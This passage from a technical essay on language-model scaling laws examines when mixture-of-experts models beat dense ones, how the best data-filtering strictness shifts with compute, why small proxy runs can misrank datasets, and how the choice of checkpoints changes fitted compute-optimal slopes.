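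The rest of the loss can't reverse that lead. When an MoE and a dense model have the same number of active parameters, the MoE has 43 times as many parameters in total. Even with standard-size experts, the dense model's size term is at most about 0.045 better than the MoE's, while its data term is 0.32 worse. So with both earlier assumptions restored, at 130 billion tokens and G = 1, the fitted formulas still predict that the MoE has the lower loss at every size.

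The later conference version of the paper (Ludziejewski, Krajewski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same constants and adds a calculation of where the dense model overtakes the MoE. The crossings are at 251 billion parameters for 10 billion training tokens, 1.9 trillion parameters for 130 billion tokens and 10 trillion parameters for 1 trillion tokens. Solving the equation again gives these values only if the dense model's parameter count is set equal to the MoE's total parameter count, which means comparing the MoE with a dense model that uses about 43 times as much compute per token. The dense model also does better below the crossing and worse above it, the reverse of what the explanation requires.

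The table shows the predicted losses at 130 billion tokens with standard-size experts, both ways.

| Dense model's parameters | Dense loss | MoE loss, same active parameters | MoE loss, same total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.70 | 2.40 | 3.05 |
| 100 billion | 2.18 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| 1 trillion | 2.01 | 1.73 | 2.03 |
| 10 trillion | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.83 |

Other fits in the paper lead to the same conclusion. For models with 16 times the feed-forward parameters instead of 64, the MoE data term is 57.07/D^0.169, which crosses the dense term at about 70 million tokens. When Krajewski and colleagues excluded the 20% of runs with the lowest losses to test the stability of the 64-fold fit, the MoE term became 26.7/D^0.140. This has the same coefficient as the dense term but a larger exponent, so the two terms cross at one token. The crossing point is therefore poorly determined,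 but none of these fits puts it near 130 billion tokens.

Training length could still have contributed to the earlier forecast. The runs behind these constants had at least about 330 training tokens per active parameter, whereas the forecast concerned models with fewer than two, so the formulas may be wrong in that range. Krajewski and colleagues never trained dense models on more than 66 billion tokens, so the dense losses at 130 billion are also extrapolations. Their data can't show whether dense models beat mixture-of-experts models when both are severely undertrained.

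### How a fit could forecast a reversal that never happens

The form of Clark and colleagues' formula offers another possible explanation. It makes the log of the ratio of MoE loss to dense loss linear in log N_act. If the MoE's advantage shrinks with model size, the line must eventually cross zero, even though an advantage can shrink without ever disappearing.

For example, suppose that dense models follow the three-term law with the Chinchilla constants used in the previous section, that experts always halve the term for model size, and that every model trains on 130 billion tokens. By construction, the MoE has the lower loss at every size. Its advantage falls from 22 per cent at 15 million active parameters to 7 per cent at 1.3 billion, because the unpredictable part of the text and the token term make up more of the loss as models grow. A straight line through those two points, drawn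 as Clark and colleagues' formula requires, reaches zero at about 8.5 billion parameters. An analyst using that line would wrongly forecast that dense models win beyond that size.

A fixed token budget makes this more likely, because the token term is the same for every model size and experts don't reduce it. If larger models trained on more tokens, that term would shrink and the relative advantage would fall more slowly. This explanation is plausible but untested. Between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the S-BASE slope rises from −0.035 to −0.019 with no clear sign of flattening, but the curve in the invented example is also nearly straight over that range. Testing the explanation would require larger runs.

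### Whether experts need more tokens

Later studies disagree about whether the benefit of experts depends on training length. *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (Yun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained dense models of 100 million to 730 million parameters and versions with 4 to 32 experts. Each run used a cosine decay and lasted between 2.5 and 20 billion tokens. The gain from adding experts looked the same at every length, so the paper's formula includes no interaction between the number of experts and the number of training tokens.

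This doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and colleagues. They measured an extra 0.02 for four times the data and 512 experts. If that difference scales with the logarithms of both the data and the number of experts, it should be only about 0.017 for an eightfold range of tokens and 32 experts. Yun and colleagues' fit had a typical error of about 0.4 per cent of the loss, or roughly 0.01, so they could easily have missed an effect that small.

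In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They fitted one formula to 270 dense and MoE models, with exponents for active parameters and tokens that both depend on the number of experts. Under this formula, the best dense model for a budget of 10²⁰ operations has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens, or about 6 tokens per parameter. At the same budget, the best model with 16 experts has 810 million active parameters and is trained on 20.7 billion tokens, or about 26 per active parameter.

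Training both architectures on 10 billion tokens at this compute budget would put the MoE at a disadvantage, because that token count is almost ideal for the dense model but half the recommended amount for the MoE. The formula would still favour the MoE if each architecture used its own best split, and the predicted saving grows with the budget. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues tested one prediction by training models with 1.1 billion total parameters at equal compute. Models with 2 and 4 experts reached lower losses than the dense model, even though they used 36 and 61 per cent less compute per token.

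Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, favoured a formula without this interaction. They ran 446 experiments at Tencent, with 10 to 50 billion tokens and a separate decay for each length. Changing the token count shifted the curve of loss against model size up or down without changing its shape. Their formula uses the same token term for every MoE design, so training length can't change how two designs rank. They found that around seven active experts worked best, regardless of the token count. The formula predicted losses with an average error of 0.0059 on tests that included models of up to 9 billion total parameters and runs of up to 100 billion tokens. This is good evidence about how MoE models compare with each other, but not about how they compare with dense models.

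Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts changes mainly the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. In that case, experts would give a roughly constant saving in compute, not one that grows with the budget. The fits by Krajewski and colleagues and in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* let the exponents change, which is why their predicted savings grow.

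### When dense models do win

In every study here that compared the two at equal training compute, with no limit on total parameters, MoE models reached lower losses than dense ones. Later work has treated this result as established. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), for example, summarises earlier work on smaller experts as showing that they consistently beat dense baselines when the amount of data varies. Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa, in *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, moved on to comparing small experts with standard-size ones. However, Clark and colleagues' forecast for very large, briefly trained models remains untested, because none of these studies tested a dense model and an MoE at the cutoff sizes they gave.

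*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits its law to MoE runs of up to 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about 40 times the compute of the largest runs in Krajewski and colleagues' study. Its models have up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 79 billion in total. They are trained on 11 to 70 tokens per active parameter, much closer to the ratios that *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* recommends.

The ranking can reverse when memory limits the size of the model. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues used their formula to find the best number of experts (one expert means a dense model) for three common hardware setups. Their calculation included memory for the text the model is processing.

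| Training compute (operations) | One 24 GB processor | One 80 GB processor | Eight 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With 24 GB of memory, an MoE is best at 10²¹ training operations and a dense model is best at 10²³. The fixed memory limits the total number of parameters, so a larger compute budget can only go into more active parameters or more tokens. At small budgets, an MoE gains by using fewer active parameters and training on more tokens. At large budgets, even a dense model sees so many tokens that more data would lower its loss only slightly. For example, a dense model with 10 billion parameters would see about 1.7 trillion tokens at 10²³ operations. The dense model then does better because it uses all its parameters for every token.

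Longer training therefore favours the dense model in this comparison, whereas it favoured the MoE when Clark and colleagues kept the number of active parameters fixed. The reversal at 24 GB is a prediction for training budgets far larger than those in the experiments behind it. The runs shown alongside the fit used 0.5 to 16 billion training tokens, and the direct test at 1.1 billion parameters used about 10²⁰ operations.

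## Why the better dataset depends on the budget

The ranking of two datasets can reverse as the token budget grows, just as the ranking of two architectures can. A strictly filtered dataset is small, so a long run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. Larger training runs also seem to benefit from more varied text, even when nothing repeats. Some apparent reversals are measurement errors, because small proxy runs often rank datasets in the wrong order. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the budget doesn't fix any of these problems.

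### Filtered data that run out

The clearest experiments on repetition use models that learn from images and their captions. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies billions of such pairs, but many are useless, so developers score them and keep only the best.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, built a benchmark for comparing these filters. Participants design a dataset, and a standard program trains a CLIP model on it and tests the model on 38 image tasks. (CLIP models learn to match images with captions, after which they can classify images they were never trained to label.)

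Filtering changes the size of a dataset, so comparing only datasets of the same size would leave out part of a filter's effect. Gadre and colleagues instead fix the pool of candidate pairs and the number of pairs the model sees in training, and let the dataset size vary. With a budget of 12.8 billion pairs, a model makes two passes over a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs and four passes over one of 3.2 billion. The smaller dataset is therefore better only if the gain from its higher-quality pairs outweighs the harm from repeating them more often.

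The benchmark has four scales, and the pool and the budget both grow tenfold from one scale to the next. Training therefore always makes one pass over the unfiltered pool, and about ten passes over a filtered subset a tenth its size. The table shows average scores over the 38 tasks.

| Filter | Share kept | 12.8 million pairs | 128 million | 1.28 billion | 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
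| None | 100% | 0.132 | 0.258 | 0.437 | 0.621 |
| Best caption matches | 30% | 0.173 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.650 |
| Best matches that also resemble ImageNet pictures | 11% | 0.144 | 0.328 | 0.537 | 0.663 |
| LAION rule | 10% | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.501 | 0.636 |

The ranking of filters was mostly consistent across scales, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 between pairs of scales, where 1 means an identical order. But the filter that keeps 11 per cent of the data trailed the 30 per cent filter at the smallest scale and led it at the two largest. The number of passes over its data hardly changed, so extra repetition can't explain this. Perhaps the 1.4 million pairs it keeps at the smallest scale are too few to learn from, while the 1.4 billion at the largest are enough. The models also grew between scales, which may have contributed.

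Stricter filtering therefore gained ground in this benchmark as the budget grew. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found the opposite when they kept the pool at 128 million pairs and varied only the budget, from 32 million to 640 million pairs. At the larger budgets, strict filters had to repeat their data many more times:

| Share of pool kept | Passes at 32 million | Passes at 128 million | Passes at 640 million |
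|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |

At 32 million pairs, keeping the best 10 to 20 per cent by caption match gave the highest accuracy of the filters compared, and keeping 40 per cent gave the lowest. At 640 million pairs, the order was completely reversed.

The filtering rule used to build LAION, a popular public dataset, did worse still at large budgets. It keeps a pair only if an existing CLIP model gives the image and caption a similarity above 0.28, which leaves about a tenth of the pool. With a training budget of 128 million pairs, it beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, it did worse than no filter. At that point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

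### A half-life for repeated examples

Goyal and colleagues turned this loss of value into a formula. After n pairs, the error is an^b + d, where d is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b is negative, and better data have a b further below zero. Each repeat moves it towards zero:

b after k repeats = b × (½)^(k/τ)

The half-life τ is the number of repeats that halves b. To estimate these values, they ranked the pool by quality and trained a separate model on each of the best four tenths for up to ten passes. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. After the fourth pass, another pass over the best tenth helped less than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. Shrinking b from −0.18 to −0.10 takes 0.85 half-lives, so this implies a half-life of roughly four passes.

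Under the formula with that half-life, ten passes over a set reduce the error as much as one pass over four times as many fresh pairs of the same quality. No number of passes raises that factor above about 4.3.

Mixing in lower-quality data makes b worse on average but lengthens the half-life. CLIP training compares every image with the captions of other images, and a larger set supplies more comparisons. From the values for each tenth of the data, Goyal and colleagues predicted that keeping the best 10 per cent would work best for budgets up to 100 million pairs, 20 per cent up to 350 million, and 30 per cent after that. They trained on the mixtures only to check the predictions, which were accurate.

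These results may not carry over directly to other pools or to language models. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size, Goyal and colleagues suggest that a pool ten times larger might postpone the reversal well beyond 40 passes. They used a single batch size and don't know whether their constants hold for much larger pools. Language model training also rarely repeats data more than three or four times. Even so, a result for a filter applies only to the ratio of budget to pool at which it was tested. That ratio is always one in the benchmark by Gadre and colleagues, which is why the reversal didn't appear there.

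### Lighter filters for larger runs

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the best filter also changes with the budget when every model sees its data only once. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks, trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent, and fitted a scaling law to each version. They compared benchmark accuracy rather than training loss, because easier text gives a lower training loss whether or not it teaches the model more.

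The top 3 per cent was best below about 10²¹ operations, 10 per cent was best around 10²², and 30 per cent was best beyond 10²³. For Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text that includes rewritten documents, they summarized the trend as

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in operations. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, a web collection without the rewritten text, the best share grew more slowly:

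F = 0.006 × C^0.14

At 10²³ operations, C^0.14 is 10^(23 × 0.14) = 10^3.22, or about 1,660. Multiplying by 0.006 gives 10, so it is best to keep about the top 10 per cent. The table shows the best percentage under both formulas.

| Training compute (operations) | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 10²¹ | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 10²² | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| 10²³ | 22.5 | 10.0 |

The two collections start with almost the same best share of data to keep, but after a thousandfold increase in compute their best shares differ by more than a factor of two. Extrapolation is sensitive to the exponent, with the first formula reaching 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the second at about 10³⁰. Mizrahi and colleagues never trained near either point, and they warn that a power law may fail as the share approaches 100 per cent.

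The best percentage of data to keep seems to depend more on model size than on training length. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened training on Nemotron-CC, the best percentage grew as 0.26 × D^0.13, where D is the number of tokens. For a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, which uses about 5.5 × 10²² operations, this formula gives 10 per cent, while the formula for compute-optimal models gives 19 per cent at the same compute. Compute-optimal models in the study used a steady 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, so their size and token count each grew as roughly C^0.5, where C is compute. If the best percentage follows a power law in both model size and token count, the exponent for model size is about 0.37, nearly three times the exponent for tokens. A team that tunes its filter on a small model and only lengthens the run would therefore underestimate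 how much the best percentage rises when the model grows too.

The exact figures are uncertain. The runs behind the scaling laws used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the advice for 10²³ is an extrapolation. The study also assumed an unlimited supply of text, but the top 10 per cent of Nemotron-CC holds only 630 billion tokens, and production models train on 15 trillion or more. Training for that long would mean repeating the filtered text, which would favour lighter filters even more.

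Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) looked for the same trend in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from a small, trusted collection, and kept the documents that most resembled the trusted text. The best share to keep varied with compute, but they saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspected that extrapolation explained why their result differed from the earlier one.

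Their range of compute may also have been too small to show the trend clearly. The largest run in their list of settings had 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and the smallest used about 6 × 10¹⁸. Over that range, by the formulas, the best share rises only from about 2 per cent to 5 or 7 per cent, which noisy benchmarks could easily hide. The direction of the trend is therefore plausible for larger runs, but there is little reason to trust the exponents.

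Nait Saada and colleagues also found that as they filtered more strictly, 350-million-parameter models generally became more accurate on a set of school science questions, but their loss on the trusted collection usually fell and then rose. Strict filtering had selected text like the most distinctive part of that collection, and the models grew worse at predicting the rest. The best filter at a given budget could therefore depend on whether the models are compared by loss or by accuracy.

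### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset would be best if compute were no obstacle. For a dataset 𝒟, they define its value as the lowest loss that any model size N and any number of training steps T can reach:

L*(𝒟) = min over N and T of the loss after training on 𝒟

This removes the budget from the comparison, so a dataset that needs a huge model and a very long run ranks equal to one that reaches the same loss with little compute.

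Nobody can find this minimum for all of Common Crawl, which holds 240 trillion tokens in the version they used. So they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, applied the filters to each sample, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters until the gains levelled off or for as long as their compute allowed. Every run had its own warmup and a cosine decay that matched its length, so schedule mismatch can't explain the results. Their main measure was the average loss on three collections of text, and they tuned weight decay for each model. They kept the best of five checkpoints from each run, which was almost always the last.

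The filters differed greatly in how much of the smallest sample they left:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million |
| Contains common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Not too repetitive | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (several rules combined) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (adds a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

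The unfiltered text gave the worst loss at low compute and the best at high compute, where its loss of 3.37 with a 1-billion-parameter model hadn't visibly levelled off. To beat the filtered text, it needed both a large enough model and a long enough run. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filters. With 15 million parameters, it still looked unlikely ever to beat the four lighter filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample.

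The training needed for this reversal grew faster than the sample. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. The compute required rose from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to 6 × 10²⁰, or 150 times more for a sample 15 times larger. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

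Mohri and colleagues extended these crossovers to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the data. Both gave a crossover near 10³⁰ operations, which Mohri and colleagues compare with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they imply very different runs. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters that makes roughly 42 passes over Common Crawl. Four passes at the same compute imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both runs are also far outside the range of the experiments, whose largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. Some of the crossovers used in the fit were extrapolated from runs that stopped too soon.

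### Why a large model tolerates junk

To test how bad text affects a model, Mohri and colleagues added junk to the 670-million-token sample. Some was random strings of letters, and the rest was other web documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original sample. The 15-million-parameter model was consistently worse with the shuffled documents. But shuffled documents still show which words tend to appear together, and a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens.

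One possible explanation is that a large model can learn to handle junk separately from useful text, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. Mohri and colleagues proved that when the inputs for different tasks don't overlap, a simple linear model learns every task exactly if it has enough capacity and has to drop some tasks if it doesn't. If transformers work similarly, that would explain why model size so strongly affected which filter was best in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues.

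The benefit has limits. Shuffled documents made the model worse at predicting the first token of a document, because nothing before that token shows whether the rest will be scrambled. False text that looks like good text would probably do more harm than obvious junk. To see how common such text was, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions on four subjects and had a language model classify them. Documents supporting the correct answer were more than ten times as common as those refuting it, though the check was small.

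The DCLM-Baseline set had only 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse only because it was so small. Mohri and colleagues reran the test with 100 million tokens from that filter, and looser filters and unfiltered text still did better. Other features of the design also limit the conclusion. The experiments used only dense models, left out any reordering or reweighting of the data, and didn't cover training after the main run. The samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full Common Crawl and come from before 2023, when the web held less text written by AI.

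The biggest objection is that developers have limited compute. Mizrahi and colleagues found that their filtered text had a compute multiplier of about 4.7 over the unfiltered collections, judged by benchmark accuracy at 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Both unfiltered collections had already been lightly cleaned, so raw Common Crawl might have done worse. Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering will remain important while compute is scarce. Their result is strongest as a warning that a filter's advantage at one budget may not hold at a larger one.

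### Small runs that rank datasets wrongly

The reversals described so far come from real changes in how useful a dataset is, but others come from the small proxy runs used to compare datasets. Data teams usually train a small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings and recommend the one that performs best. Another team then tunes the settings for that dataset before the large run. The settings used in the small runs may have favoured the wrong candidate.

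Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested this practice with more than 20,000 training runs. They prepared 23 data recipes, which varied the mix of sources, filter strictness and removal of duplicates, and included three well-known web collections. For each recipe they tuned the training settings of a larger target model of up to 1 billion parameters, and they treated the resulting ranking of recipes as correct. They then checked how well small models of 70 to 125 million parameters reproduced that ranking.

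At standard learning rates, 0.0003 or 0.001 depending on the model, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. If a team kept only the few best recipes from a standard-rate proxy, its final model's loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe.

A small change in learning rate reversed the ranking of DCLM and a copy with stricter deduplication. DCLM did better on both loss and benchmarks at the lower rate, and the stricter copy did at the higher rate. Both rates were near the best for the small model.

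Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a single step of gradient descent. If g is the training gradient, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, H is the curvature of the validation loss and η is the learning rate, then one step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η(g_val · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well a step on the training data also reduces the loss on the validation text. The second is the penalty for taking a large step on a curved loss surface. At a very low learning rate, η² is tiny, so the first term determines how the datasets rank. At a normal learning rate, the second term can outweigh the first.

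Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has g_val · g = 1.0 and gᵀHg = 10, while dataset B has 0.9 and 4. At η = 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and a step on B lowers it by 0.0088. At η = 0.05, A lowers it by 0.0375 and B by 0.040. The reductions are equal at η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.9)/(10 − 4), or about 0.033. Above that rate, A's higher curvature outweighs its larger first-order gain.

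Gradient noise also makes a dataset look worse until the learning rate is lowered. A very low rate suppresses both effects. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend ranking datasets at rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They also prove, for a simplified network, that if the network is wide enough and the rate low enough, it ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would.

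A model trained at such a rate learns very little, so this method tests something narrower than a normal run. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the first term as a measure of how similar the training text is to the validation text. A ranking by similarity could undervalue text that becomes useful only later in training or to a large model. It also gives one order for all budgets, while the experiments with filters suggest that the right order changes with the budget. The study couldn't test this across large differences in scale, because its target models had at most 1 billion parameters. It also used only single passes over the data, and nobody yet knows how to shrink a run that repeats its data without changing how much each example repeats.

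Small runs are sometimes more reliable. Gadre and colleagues found that changing the number of training steps or the batch size hardly changed the ranking of their image-text filters. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on mixtures of clean and deliberately damaged text, and fitted a three-term law to each combination of training and test text. The ranking of the datasets depended only mildly on model size and token count. Small runs may work well when the candidate datasets differ greatly in one obvious respect, and may fail when the candidates are close.

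Small differences between datasets can also be due to chance. Mizrahi and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and data order, and the models' average benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points. At 140 billion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline filter scored 61.0 and a version of their own filter scored 60.9. At 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline scored 64.8 and their filter scored 65.0. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of a single run, so the reversal could be due to chance.

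Some tests also can't separate datasets until the budget is large enough. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb scored 27.4 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, it scored 52.8. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the scores were 54.6 and 63.1, so the advantage of filtering fell from 25 points to under 9. At a much smaller budget, both models would probably have been guessing.

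### Changing the data during the decay

A run can also use several datasets in sequence. Developers often save high-quality, recent or specialised text for the last phase of training, when the learning rate is falling. *Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024) proposed increasing the share of small, specialised datasets at the end of training, to balance the variety of general web text against the denser information in specialised text. The effect of specialised data on hard benchmarks appears only at large budgets, so testing every balance would require full runs, which would take too much compute.

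This practice makes sense if the most useful examples change during a run. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tests this by resuming training for 10,000 steps from checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Each continuation shifts 10 percentage points of sampling probability from examples that a reference run learned early to examples that it learned at some other stage. As training went on, the most useful examples became those that the reference run had learned later, so a fixed mixture can't suit the whole run.

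However, if the learning rate decays on different text, the final loss no longer measures the original dataset alone. Suppose a team trains on general web text for 80 per cent of a run, then switches to a selected mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 20 per cent. The final loss reflects what the model learned from the web text, the drop that any decay would produce, and the effect of the new mixture. To separate these effects, the team would need to repeat the decay from the same checkpoint on the original text. Otherwise, a weak web dataset followed by a good mixture could appear better than a stronger dataset used for the whole run.

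The result also applies only to that position in the schedule. With a linear decay over the last fifth, the final phase supplies 20 per cent of the tokens but only about 11 per cent of the summed learning rate. A dataset that wins there works well at the end of training, when the updates are small and the model has already learned the basics. It might still be a worse main dataset than one that adds little at the end.

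A longer run changes the test again, because specialised datasets are small. If a team uses a selected set of 10 billion tokens for the whole of the last fifth of training, the model sees the set twice in a 100-billion-token run and 20 times in a trillion-token run. The repetition that undermined the strict image filters could undermine this set too. The team could shorten the final phase or mix in more general text, but the recipe would then differ from the one that won the small comparison.

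## Which checkpoints enter the fit

A long training run leaves dozens or hundreds of checkpoints, each with its own loss, token count and learning rate, so researchers have to decide which losses to fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) released more than 4,000 checkpoints and fitted scaling laws to different subsets of their losses. For the same 22 models, the best model size grew as C^0.46 when they fitted one subset and as C^0.80 when they fitted another, where C is compute. If those two laws agreed at 10²¹ operations, their recommended sizes would differ by about a factor of ten at 10²⁴.

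### What each choice measures

The final checkpoint of a run with a matched schedule gives the loss a model reaches when training is planned for the run's token budget, which is usually what a developer wants to know. However, each run supplies only one point, so collecting enough points for a fit takes a lot of compute.

Fitting every checkpoint of a constant-rate run gives many more points for the same compute, but all of these losses include the excess caused by a high learning rate. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate differs between checkpoints, so the fit mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of a falling rate. Checkpoints from one run also share starting weights and a peak learning rate, so a poorly chosen peak makes every loss from that run too high. A fit that treats 175 such losses as independent measurements will look more certain than it is.

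A branched decay, which starts from a checkpoint of a constant-rate run, estimates the loss of a complete run of about that length.

Some researchers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. That loss reflects both the best point in the run and favorable measurement noise. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured losses differ only by independent noise, the lowest will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be about 2.5 below. The candidate with more saved checkpoints therefore gets an unfair advantage unless the researchers measure the chosen checkpoint again on separate text.

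Averaging the weights of several checkpoints imitates learning-rate decay without further training. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the parameter bounces around its best value, and averaging n independent positions divides both the variance and the excess loss by n. The invented model A had a loss of 2.053 at the high learning rate and 2.005 after the decay. Averaging ten of its checkpoints, spaced at least 50 steps apart, would also give about 2.005.

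In flat directions, the parameter is still moving toward its best value, so averaging in older checkpoints leaves it farther away than the newest checkpoint. If the distance to the best value halves every 6,900 steps, an average over the last 6,900 steps is about 44 per cent farther away than the newest checkpoint. The length of the averaging window could therefore favour one candidate over another. McLeish and colleagues note that the SlimPajama study encouraged averaging in scaling-law work because it tends to produce better models.

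### How the slope moved in Gemstones

The 22 models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers, and widths from 256 to 3,072. McLeish and colleagues trained each on 350 billion tokens of Dolma, an open text collection, and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens. After a short warmup, the learning rate stayed constant at a level adjusted for model size.

They also built a decayed set by taking the checkpoints at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 billion tokens and training each on 10 per cent more tokens while the learning rate fell linearly to zero. The decayed checkpoints have seen 11 to 110 billion tokens. In a further test, they repeated the first 100 billion tokens of training at half the learning rate.

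They fitted each set in two ways. The envelope fit uses only the models on the lower convex hull of a plot of loss against compute, which is the line a string would follow if pulled tight beneath the points. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead used the best model in each narrow band of compute, but that worked badly here because many bands contained only models clearly worse than the frontier. The parametric fit applies the three-term law to all the points.

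The table gives the slope from each fit. The best model size grows as compute raised to this power. The last column is a rough calculation, explained below.

| Checkpoints in the fit | Tokens seen | Envelope fit | Parametric fit | Slope expected from the range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undecayed | up to 350 billion | 0.458 | 0.697 | 0.42 |
| Undecayed, early | up to 100 billion | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.49 |
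| Undecayed, late | over 120 billion | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.78 |
| Undecayed, half learning rate | up to 100 billion | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| Decayed | 11 to 110 billion | 0.597 | 0.699 | 0.62 |

Decay raises the envelope slope by about 0.10 when the decayed runs, which stop at 110 billion tokens, are compared with undecayed checkpoints up to 100 billion. Including all the undecayed checkpoints gives an apparent increase of 0.14, but that comparison is less fair because the token budgets don't match. Over a thousandfold extrapolation in compute, a slope difference of 0.10 doubles the recommended model size.

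Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because the decayed set has no losses below 11 billion tokens. The cheapest point in any set is the smallest model at its lowest token count, and the lowest loss normally belongs to the largest model at its highest token count. Between those two points, model size grows 40-fold, and compute grows by 40 times the ratio of the highest token count to the lowest. A straight line between them on logarithmic axes has a slope of

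log 40 / (log 40 + log(D_max / D_min))

where D_max and D_min are the highest and lowest token counts in the set. The last column of the table uses this formula, with 2 billion tokens as the lowest count for the sets that include early checkpoints. It contains no measured losses, yet it comes within about 0.04 of every slope in the envelope column.

By this estimate, starting at 11 billion tokens instead of 2 billion would raise the slope by about 0.13 even if decay had no effect on the best model size. The Gemstones slopes are therefore weak evidence that decay changes how compute should be split. Porian and colleagues, who covered the same budgets with and without decay, found that decay hardly changed the exponent. A cleaner test would be to fit the undecayed Gemstones losses at every 10 billion tokens from 10 to 100 billion and compare that slope with the decayed one.

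The same reasoning explains the extreme slope of 0.80. Beyond 120 billion tokens, even the 2-billion-parameter model has trained on at least 60 tokens per parameter, and the smallest model on at least 2,400, so every model in this set has trained for longer than is efficient for its size. Because the token count cannot fall below 120 billion, a smaller compute budget can only mean a smaller model, and model size appears to grow almost in proportion to compute.

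The parametric fit is much steadier than the envelope fit. Its slope was 0.699 for both the decayed set and the matching undecayed set, and fell only to 0.674 at half the learning rate. It uses points both on and far from the frontier, so the ends of the range matter less. But its slopes of about 0.70 are far from the 0.46 to 0.50 that the envelope fit gave on the same undecayed losses. Both fits are meant to describe the same frontier, so at least one is wrong, and the parametric fit's stability does not show that it is the correct one.

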